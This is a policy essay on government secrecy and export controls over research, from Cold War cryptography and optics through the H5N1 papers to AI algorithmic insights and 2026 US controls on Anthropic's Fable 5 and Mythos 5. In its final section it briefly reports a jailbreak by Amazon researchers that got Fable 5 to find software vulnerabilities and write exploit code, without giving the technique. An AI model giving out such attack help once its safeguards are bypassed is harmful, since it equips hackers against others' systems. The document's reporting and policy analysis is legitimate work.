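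The officials had applied the restrictions very broadly. One author, Sakai, who taught physics at the University of Massachusetts, said that everything in his papers came from the open literature or his own group's experiment. By the following February, Physics Today expected many of the withdrawn papers to be cleared and published in the proceedings after some months of secrecy.

The rules also disrupted a meeting in New Orleans that month. An Army scientist withdrew an unclassified paper on guiding missiles with optical fibres after his superiors called it sensitive. The other speakers then withdrew too, and the organisers cancelled the session. In the exhibition hall nearby, Hughes Aircraft spent the whole meeting displaying a fibre system that could be used to guide missiles, and the Army didn't complain.

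### The Corson report and NSDD-189

A National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already examining whether such controls made sense. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel concluded that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to the loss of American technology. It had looked closely at the cases in which the Soviet Union obtained something critical. Officials showed it no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication, though the panel acknowledged that some of the evidence was fragmentary. It judged the EAR and the ITAR ineffective and inappropriate for restricting university research.

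*Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report, allowed for a few grey areas in which limited controls might be justified. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application, and to have direct military uses or involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States also had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. Many AI training methods would pass the first test. Most would fail the last if laboratories in China could find the same methods on their own.

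The Defense Department was not convinced, and in 1985 it published a Soviet estimate of how much American conferences had helped Soviet military research. *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a 1986 article in the bulletin of the Materials Research Society, reports the estimate as roughly 100 person-years of work saved by data from about 35 conferences. This is evidence of leakage, and the department argued that the Soviets had chosen the conferences in advance. But the saving comes to about three person-years per conference, which is small given how many American papers the controls could disrupt.

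Officials also struggled to agree among themselves. Physics Today counted 44 separate efforts in about ten departments and agencies to study or carry out export controls. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies was 700 pages long and classified, so a scientist couldn't check whether her work was on it. A White House group wrote seven drafts of a policy on scientific communication in early 1983 but disbanded without agreeing on any of them.

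Scientific and engineering societies became less cooperative. In 1985 the presidents of 12 of them told the Defense Secretary that they would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions at their meetings. That September President Reagan signed NSDD-189, which made classification the normal means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. Physics Today described the directive as an attempt to calm the trouble that the government had caused.

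The directive made it much harder for an official to show up the night before a conference and frighten people into silence. It didn't settle every argument, because it relied on the term "fundamental research", which scientists had seldom used. In 1986, a security official at the Energy Department thought at least ten definitions of the term were circulating there.

### An export licence for a bird flu paper, 2011–15

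The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin made a hybrid virus that could do the same. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September, and he and Kawaoka submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

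In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Fischer and colleagues note that observers considered this unprecedented in the life sciences. The board could only advise, but the authors and both journals held off on publishing. Thirty-nine flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

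The board wanted health officials and other scientists with a good reason to receive the full details, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, most experts concluded that it would be too hard to set one up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, after reading revised versions, the board reversed itself and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

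The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. It relied on the European Union's rules for dual-use goods, which cover technology for producing dangerous pathogens. Fouchier said he would send the paper without one, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

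The Dutch government's handling of Fouchier's paper is the clearest case of a government using export control on a scientific manuscript. It worked only in that Fouchier unwillingly asked for permission. *Science* had received the first version of the paper the year before, without a licence. By the time Dutch officials made their decision, Fouchier's general approach was also public and the American board had withdrawn its objection. A refusal would have protected little and caused an enormous row.

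Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. Because the rules exist to stop weapons from spreading, the court read the exemptions for basic research and public information narrowly and held that Fouchier's paper qualified for neither. An appeal court annulled this ruling in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence, so European scientists who work on listed pathogens still have no final answer. The American rules, the EAR, were more permissive and let authors send manuscripts to journals freely.

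### The conditions that made secrecy hold

The nuclear secrets lasted partly because few people could do the work, the materials were scarce, and the state was paying. The table compares these three factors across the four episodes and AI research.

| | Experts | Scarce materials | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | A small circle at first, then a huge state project | Uranium, plutonium and the plants to make them | Universities, then the state |
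| Cryptography | A few dozen academics, outside government | None | Universities, the NSF and companies |
| Optics | Hundreds at a single conference | Some specialised equipment | Often the Defense Department |
| H5N1 | A small number of flu laboratories | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Governments |
| AI research | About 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, and many more people elsewhere | Large numbers of chips, but only for big training runs | Mostly companies |

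Restricting AI research would be most like restricting nuclear physics if a government covered only the few hundred people Scher thinks are critical to the most advanced models. It could vet them and bring them into a closed project. Trying to cover the whole field would be more like the San Diego conference. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the NSA's review system might not suit other subjects, because cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year and the agency had its own experts to read them. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers saw a problem in the same share of those as the NSA did in the 46 it reviewed, they would have to negotiate over nearly 900 papers.

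The nuclear comparison is weakest on materials. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may play the role in AI that fissile material plays in nuclear weapons, and that algorithms may correspond to nuclear science. If they are right, the nuclear record supports controlling chips more than controlling papers, since a few newcomers could work out a bomb design but couldn't make plutonium. But physics sets a minimum on the plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for the chips AI would need with better algorithms. Controls on chips would therefore have to be combined with secrecy about algorithms in a way that controls on plutonium did not.

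State funding gave officials leverage over scientists in all four episodes. The Pentagon could ask the San Diego speakers about the source of their funding, and the NSF could write a review clause into Adleman's grant. Companies pay for most of the research on the largest AI models, so the US government would have to rely on licences, contracts or persuasion instead.

Scientists also cooperated more when they shared the fear behind the restriction. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* made this point in 1981 by contrasting cryptographers, who saw no emergency, with the atomic scientists, who stopped publishing before the government had understood the danger. Many AI researchers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but many others think it far-fetched, so a request for the whole field to stop publishing would probably meet some refusals like the one Szilard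 got from Paris.

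## Whether algorithmic insights can be contained

Even if a laboratory tries to keep a finding secret, it could still get out. Someone elsewhere might make the same discovery, an employee might take it to a new job, a spy might steal it, or a rival might work it out from a model that uses it. The secret lasts only as long as the fastest of these routes takes, so blocking three of them may gain a company very little if the fourth is fast.

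### Independent rediscovery

The best-known cases of fast replication began with a public release. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories followed within months.

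DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after the first closed reasoning model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a benchmark called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable reasoning model with open weights, meaning weights that anyone can download. R1 still fell short of the leading models on that benchmark. GPT-4's earlier lead over open models lasted more than a year.

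All of these periods start from a release, and OpenAI must have had its reasoning method for some time before it released o1, so the secret lasted longer than four months. But every rival also learned from the release that the approach worked. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others know it is worth the effort. A company that hid both the method and the model would not give rivals that hint.

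Companies find it hard to contain algorithmic insights. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Outsiders already knew what the model could do, even though they couldn't use it.

A lack of ideas may hold copiers back less than other obstacles do. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how models like GPT-3 spread, ranks the difficulty of hiring people who could train large models as the second largest obstacle, ahead of the difficulty of discovering the insights independently. But GPT-3 came with a published paper, so the study provides little evidence about how long a rival would take without one.

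### How much computing power a discovery takes

If only a handful of companies could afford the experiments behind a discovery, few others could repeat it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations used in the models and, from the paper that introduced each one, estimated how many operations the experiments had used and how powerful the hardware was.

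Scher noted that about half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. The transformer's developers used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of a single H100's capacity. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips to test. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

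Thousands of university groups and small companies could afford eight H100s, and any of them might repeat a discovery that a large company had withheld, which makes secrecy harder to maintain. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that even strict limits on computing would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combined them with other measures.

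His estimates could be wrong in either direction. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. He also couldn't include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which matter most here. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less computing power. And having enough computing power to run an experiment doesn't mean that anyone will think of it.

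The amount of hardware behind new innovations has also roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Far fewer groups have that many, so secrets might become easier to keep.

### Insights that only show their value at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another reason why a small group might miss an important insight. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much computing power each needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes they tested reduced the computing power needed by the same modest factor at every size, usually less than 1.5 and in a few cases around 2.

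The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM, the older design it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing power behind a typical notable model of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to an early transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 352. The 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more data also mattered more at scale. It made little difference at the sizes on which researchers had based the older rule for balancing model size and data, but cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 sizes.

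Together these two insights account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A company therefore wouldn't have to guard everything equally well. If future progress follows the same pattern, most of the benefit of secrecy would come from protecting a few rare insights, and nearly all the papers a review board read would be about small improvements.

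A small laboratory might discard one of these rare insights because the gain looked ordinary in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. A company with a huge cluster can test an idea at scale, and the result may be more valuable than the idea itself. Many ideas are already public, so an engineer who tells a friend which of them still works at a thousand times the size saves the friend a very expensive experiment. This kind of secret is also among the easiest to leak, because it can be stated in one sentence.

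The transformer supports both studies, because its inventors needed very little hardware and its advantage grew enormously with scale. But a gain of 7.9 times is hard to overlook, so a small group that found the transformer would have known that it was good, though not how good.

The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also covered innovations only up to 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

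### Staff and spies

A departing employee can give a new employer an insight on the first day. Epoch notes that researchers often move in both directions between the companies with the most computing power and those with less, such as from OpenAI to Mistral in Paris. Moves from America to China are probably less common. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. If so, most insights that leave with staff go to another American company, and export controls don't restrict those moves.

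One measure of what staff could take with them is how many months pass before the public learns the same things. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* tries to estimate this delay for safety research, model capabilities and algorithms. It relies on the writer's own judgement, which he compared with informal answers from company staff. He would like someone to do a proper survey.

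Public evidence about theft is even scarcer, because a skilled thief leaves no sign and a company that notices has reasons to keep quiet. RAND points out that an insight can leak when the wrong person sees a screen. Situational Awareness claimed in 2024 that a spy could steal secrets simply by going to any San Francisco party or looking through the office windows. It predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and outsiders still can't tell whether the prediction came true.

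Theft doesn't necessarily make an insight public, since, as Scher notes, a state that steals secrets could keep them from spreading further. A theft by China is a complete failure for someone who wants to stay ahead of China, but for someone who wants to slow the whole field, it is less bad than a paper that everyone can read.

### What a released model gives away

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation, without learning how the developer produced those abilities. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on to smaller models.

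Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. But distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition test. A distilled copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. A company that wants its model to reason well in many settings usually also has to train it by trial and error, which requires its own equipment and methods.

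A developer can keep an insight secret and still lose much of the advantage it gave. Restricting access to the model would prevent this, but the developer would lose the revenue that pays for the research. Publishing the weights gives away more, because anyone can then examine the network's design directly.

### The lag between open and closed models

The most common evidence that nothing stays secret for long is how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI measures this lag using a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag was six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

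Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

None of these figures shows how long an insight stays secret. An open model can catch up because its developer found a different method, read a published paper, copied a closed model's answers or bought more chips. It can also stay behind for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If all the secrets of San Francisco's AI companies leaked tomorrow, those two developers would still have far fewer chips and would need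 perhaps three months to train a new model.

The lag also depends on what companies choose to release. It would shrink if a leading company published its weights, even if no idea had leaked. The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so it leaves out the months when the developer used the method privately.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of each model's score on a knowledge test came from computing power, from progress shared by the whole field, and from the company that made it. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

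Companies differed in efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers from the same computing power, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Mertens and colleagues count good data and skilled engineering in this advantage as well as secret methods, so it is an upper limit on how much the secrets contributed. The advantage is also an average over more than two years, so it doesn't show that any single secret lasted long. A company could maintain it with a series of secrets that each lasted a few months.

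### Research published in China

Researchers in China, largely beyond the reach of American law, also publish their own insights. Their share of frontier research is hard to calculate because the leading American companies publish so little that nobody knows the total, but it clearly isn't small. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so his list probably overstates the Chinese share.

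DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of its methods. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how the company trained a leading model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training at 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3 that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is roughly right, a Chinese company has published the kind of insight that an American secrecy rule would mainly be intended to hide.

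Several of the strongest open models in Epoch's data, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5, also come from China. American secrecy would have little effect on what these companies discover and publish. Secrecy could help their reputation, since they would get credit for publishing anything an American laboratory had found first and withheld.

Chinese openness may not last. Epoch notes that Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and a Chinese company that took the lead would have the same commercial reasons for secrecy as OpenAI. The Chinese government could also restrict publication. But a restriction that depends on the voluntary cooperation of foreign companies is weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that without worldwide enforcement, even a pact between the United States and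 China would hold for only a couple of years, until the next closest country caught up.

It is less clear that Chinese laboratories are closing the gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that leads disappear in months. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said more recently that the gap may be widening. Both claims are about finished models, which depend on chips as well as ideas.

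### How many months a secret is worth

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco who halved the cost of training keeps her method secret. The effect on a rival depends on how fast the rest of the field is improving. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, then *m* months of ordinary progress cut it by *g* to the power *m*/12. Setting this equal to *f*, the factor that one insight saves, gives

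*m* = 12 × ln(*f*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Barnett uses a *g* of about 3, close to the rate RAND cites. The engineer's method has an *f* of 2, so it is worth 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months of progress. If the field were improving sixfold a year, the same method would be worth only 4.6 months. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress gives a slower rate, about 2.1.

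| Computing power saved by the insight | Months of progress at *g* = 2.1 | At *g* = 3 | At *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 2-fold | 11.2 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 37.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 |

The delays in the table assume that the rival never gets the insight. If a company in Shanghai instead finds the engineer's method four months after she does, a result it could have reached immediately with her method arrives four months late. A result it would have reached after three months arrives one month late, and anything it would have reached after four months or more arrives on time. The delay is therefore never longer than the time to rediscovery or the number of months in the table, whichever is shorter.

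Several secrets can be worth more than one. Three insights that each save a factor of two would together save a factor of eight if they were independent, worth 22.7 months at *g* = 3. In practice, insights overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total saving was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. With the same overlap, the three insights would be worth about 15 months.

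If the company in Shanghai found all three insights within four months, its delay would still be at most four months. If it had to find them one after another, at four months each, the delay could reach eight months. By then it would have two of the three, and eight months of ordinary progress would have made up for lacking the third.

A company that keeps making and withholding discoveries can maintain a steady lead. If each secret lasts four months, a rival is always missing the last four months of the company's discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of the field's progress, the rival is missing only two months' worth of progress. To get a longer lead, the company has to make its secrets last longer, not just have more of them.

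The formula assumes that the rival's other research continues at the same speed, which is reasonable when one company withholds one method. If every company withheld everything, each would waste time repeating others' work, and *g* might fall. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, and it allows for this effect. In its model, secrecy could delay them substantially, but they still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress. For someone who wants to slow all capabilities research, a lower *g* would matter more than any single secret.

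*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also casts some doubt on *g*, because it disputes that training efficiency improves exponentially at all. It argues that much of the work consists of optimisations for one set-up, each with a ceiling, and that important changes such as reinforcement learning from human feedback don't translate into a saving in computing power. An optimisation for one company's chips would be of little use to a thief who has different chips. Nobody could assign an *f* to reinforcement learning from human feedback, so we can't use the formula to estimate what keeping it secret would have been worth.

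### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research will probably shorten the time to rediscovery. A company could set thousands of copies of a model to work on the same problem, and one of them might find in a week what took a rival's staff a year. These systems would also raise *g*, so each secret would be worth fewer months. Four months might then cover far more progress than they do now, which is why Redwood Research warns against treating a month of inside information as a fixed amount.

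The leaders would have these systems first and could run more copies of them. Epoch expects this to widen the gap in capabilities within a few years, even if the gap in chips stays the same. Stolen weights would also become more dangerous, because a thief who took a model that could do research could use it to rediscover its developer's methods, including ones nobody had written down.

A shortage of chips would still limit what anyone could do with better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals the computing power used for training, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling *T* raises capability to 400. If reality is anything like this, secrecy matters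 most against rivals with plenty of chips, and a small group that steals the world's best algorithms may be unable to use them.

Scher thinks AI researchers will also be much harder to find than human ones, because they are easy to copy and a small model can run on hardware people have at home. In a declared laboratory, however, they could be easier to detect than humans, because their work passes through computers that inspectors can monitor, and monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Leaks from departing employees might become rarer if fewer people understood the methods.

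### Measuring how long secrets last

Most of this argument would be easier to settle if someone measured how long outsiders take to replicate a private discovery. In one of the few known cases, outsiders independently discovered public-key cryptography within about six years of GCHQ. For AI, nearly all the available timelines start at a public release rather than at the private discovery.

Laboratories already have records of the training methods they withhold. Each could give a trusted body a time-stamped description of every important one, which the body couldn't read until an agreed date. Some years later, researchers could open the descriptions and look for the first outside paper or model that used the same method. They could also ask whether its developers had hired someone from the first laboratory, trained on answers from that laboratory's model, or found the method independently.

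Researchers measuring how long algorithmic insights stay secret would have to include those that nobody has replicated yet. Studying only the insights that became known would make secrecy look less effective than it is. Researchers should also record how much compute each method saved at small and large scale, because the average time to disclosure is of little use if minor tricks become known within weeks while an advance as important as the transformer stays secret for years.

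## How the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models worked

When the US government first used export control to cut off access to an AI model, it wanted to keep foreigners from using two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than to contain an algorithmic insight. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it for cyber defence.

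Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Officials heard about this and, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

### Eighteen days in June

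What happened next is disputed. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed the letter that reached the company late that afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

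Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans also lost access within hours of the letter, which was sent to one company and concerned foreigners. An ordinary federal rule would have taken about eight months.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), his second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models.

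| | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small group of partners | No licence needed |
| 12–26 June | None | None | Licence needed for both models |
| 26–30 June | None | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved organisations, with talks about adding more | No licence needed |

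For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the version of the model with few safeguards but formally still needed a licence for the version with many. Anthropic's two statements don't give the number of employees who lost access or describe how the company reorganised their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, so another such directive might not have to affect Americans.

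Anthropic also made commitments that continued after the controls ended. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* (Frenkel and Swanson) reports that, according to Lutnick's final letter, the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic made further offers, including earlier government access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for government research.

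The reversal was quick. By comparison, ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. But an official who can end a control by letter can also restart it with another letter, and Anthropic now has to plan for that.

### A rule for one company

BIS calls this instrument an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to notify a single exporter that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment period. BIS had earlier sent such letters to Nvidia to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

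News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main instruction, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In practice, this banned foreign use until the department granted a licence, though Americans could still lawfully use both models.

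Anthropic described the directive as covering every foreign national. The legal term "foreign person" is narrower and excludes permanent residents, so an engineer with a green card should have kept her access.

Outsiders couldn't check such details at first because neither side published the letter. Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, had to guess which law Lutnick was relying on. Bloomberg printed the text the next day. In it, Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown examines in turn.

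The first is the emerging-technologies section of the 2018 Act, which lets the department impose interim controls on technology essential to national security. The section normally requires an interagency process and public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. He has a point, because an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for the full procedure. But if officials can skip the procedure whenever they call a control interim, the procedure doesn't restrain them much.

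The second provision lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. This matches the reason Lutnick gave in the letter. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give his fear some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners worldwide. The controls therefore also covered people with no evident link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer writing legal software.

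Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks, among other things, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the control, and who would decide. A published rule would normally have answered most of these questions.

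### What leaves the country when a model answers

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and a server in the United States sends back the answer. Lutnick's directive can cover her only if something in that exchange is an export. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the model's weights, the answer, and her access to the model.

The weights fit most easily into the law because they are the technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers and customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign engineers. The government's legal case was therefore stronger against the people helping to build the models than against the customers it was more worried about.

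The model's answer does leave the country, and it can count as technology under the EAR even though no human wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written before the directive, describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. In at least one category of weapon, each model produced information that an expert judged likely to be controlled technical data under the ITAR. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

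Just Security argues that the exporter in such a case is the company, since it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so a company could be liable even when a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information wouldn't always help either, since a reply to one customer isn't a publication.

This could justify a control on particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, but a ban on everything the model might write is harder to justify. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

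The government's own record counts against the remaining possibility, that remote access is itself an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that House members thought BIS didn't already have that power.

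Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It isn't obvious why the rule should then cover a chat with Fable 5, even if, as the government might argue, access gives away some of the technology because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation.

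It was also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the EAR. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item whose development, production or use would require the models. The EAR's definition of "technology" does contain the word "models", but it has since at least 1996.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing controls chip shipments, so BIS didn't have to claim that a customer who uses the chips from abroad is receiving an export.

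### Was the model dangerous enough?

According to the government, a trusted company had shown officials a serious flaw in a product that anyone could use. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer business ahead of safety. If he was right, a few weeks without Fable 5 was a small sacrifice to keep the weapon from Chinese or Russian hackers.

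Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It ran the same tests on other models and says that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tried, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If so, hackers could get elsewhere anything the directive kept from them. Anthropic produced these results itself and had a great deal to lose, though it also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre found its safeguards extremely strong.

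Anthropic still fixed the flaw by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more innocent requests from programmers. So the directive improved the safeguards slightly. It is impossible to say whether a phone call and another week would have done the same, because there is disagreement about what Anthropic had refused.

The government may have had other motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting this in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government didn't plan to restrict rival models with similar abilities, which looks odd if the abilities were the problem. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source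 report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

Hoefer thinks the underlying dispute is about which of two tests the government should apply. It could control a model only if the model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or it could control any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence assumes the first test, which resembles the National Academies' advice in 1982 not to restrict research that the Soviet Union could obtain from other countries. The argument Hoefer gives for the second test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long. He also expects officials to come to favour the second test because it is easier to apply, since the first would require them to know what every other model in the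 world can do.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubts that there is a good answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he recalls that strict American controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged foreign buyers to look for other suppliers. But loose controls, he adds, mean that the technology reaches China and Russia by some route. He also does not believe that a technical fix would be permanent.

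### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic didn't sue over the directive, but its customer Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike it down. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and its developers in Canada had been working with Fable 5. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company couldn't catch up with competitors that got ahead while the model was off.

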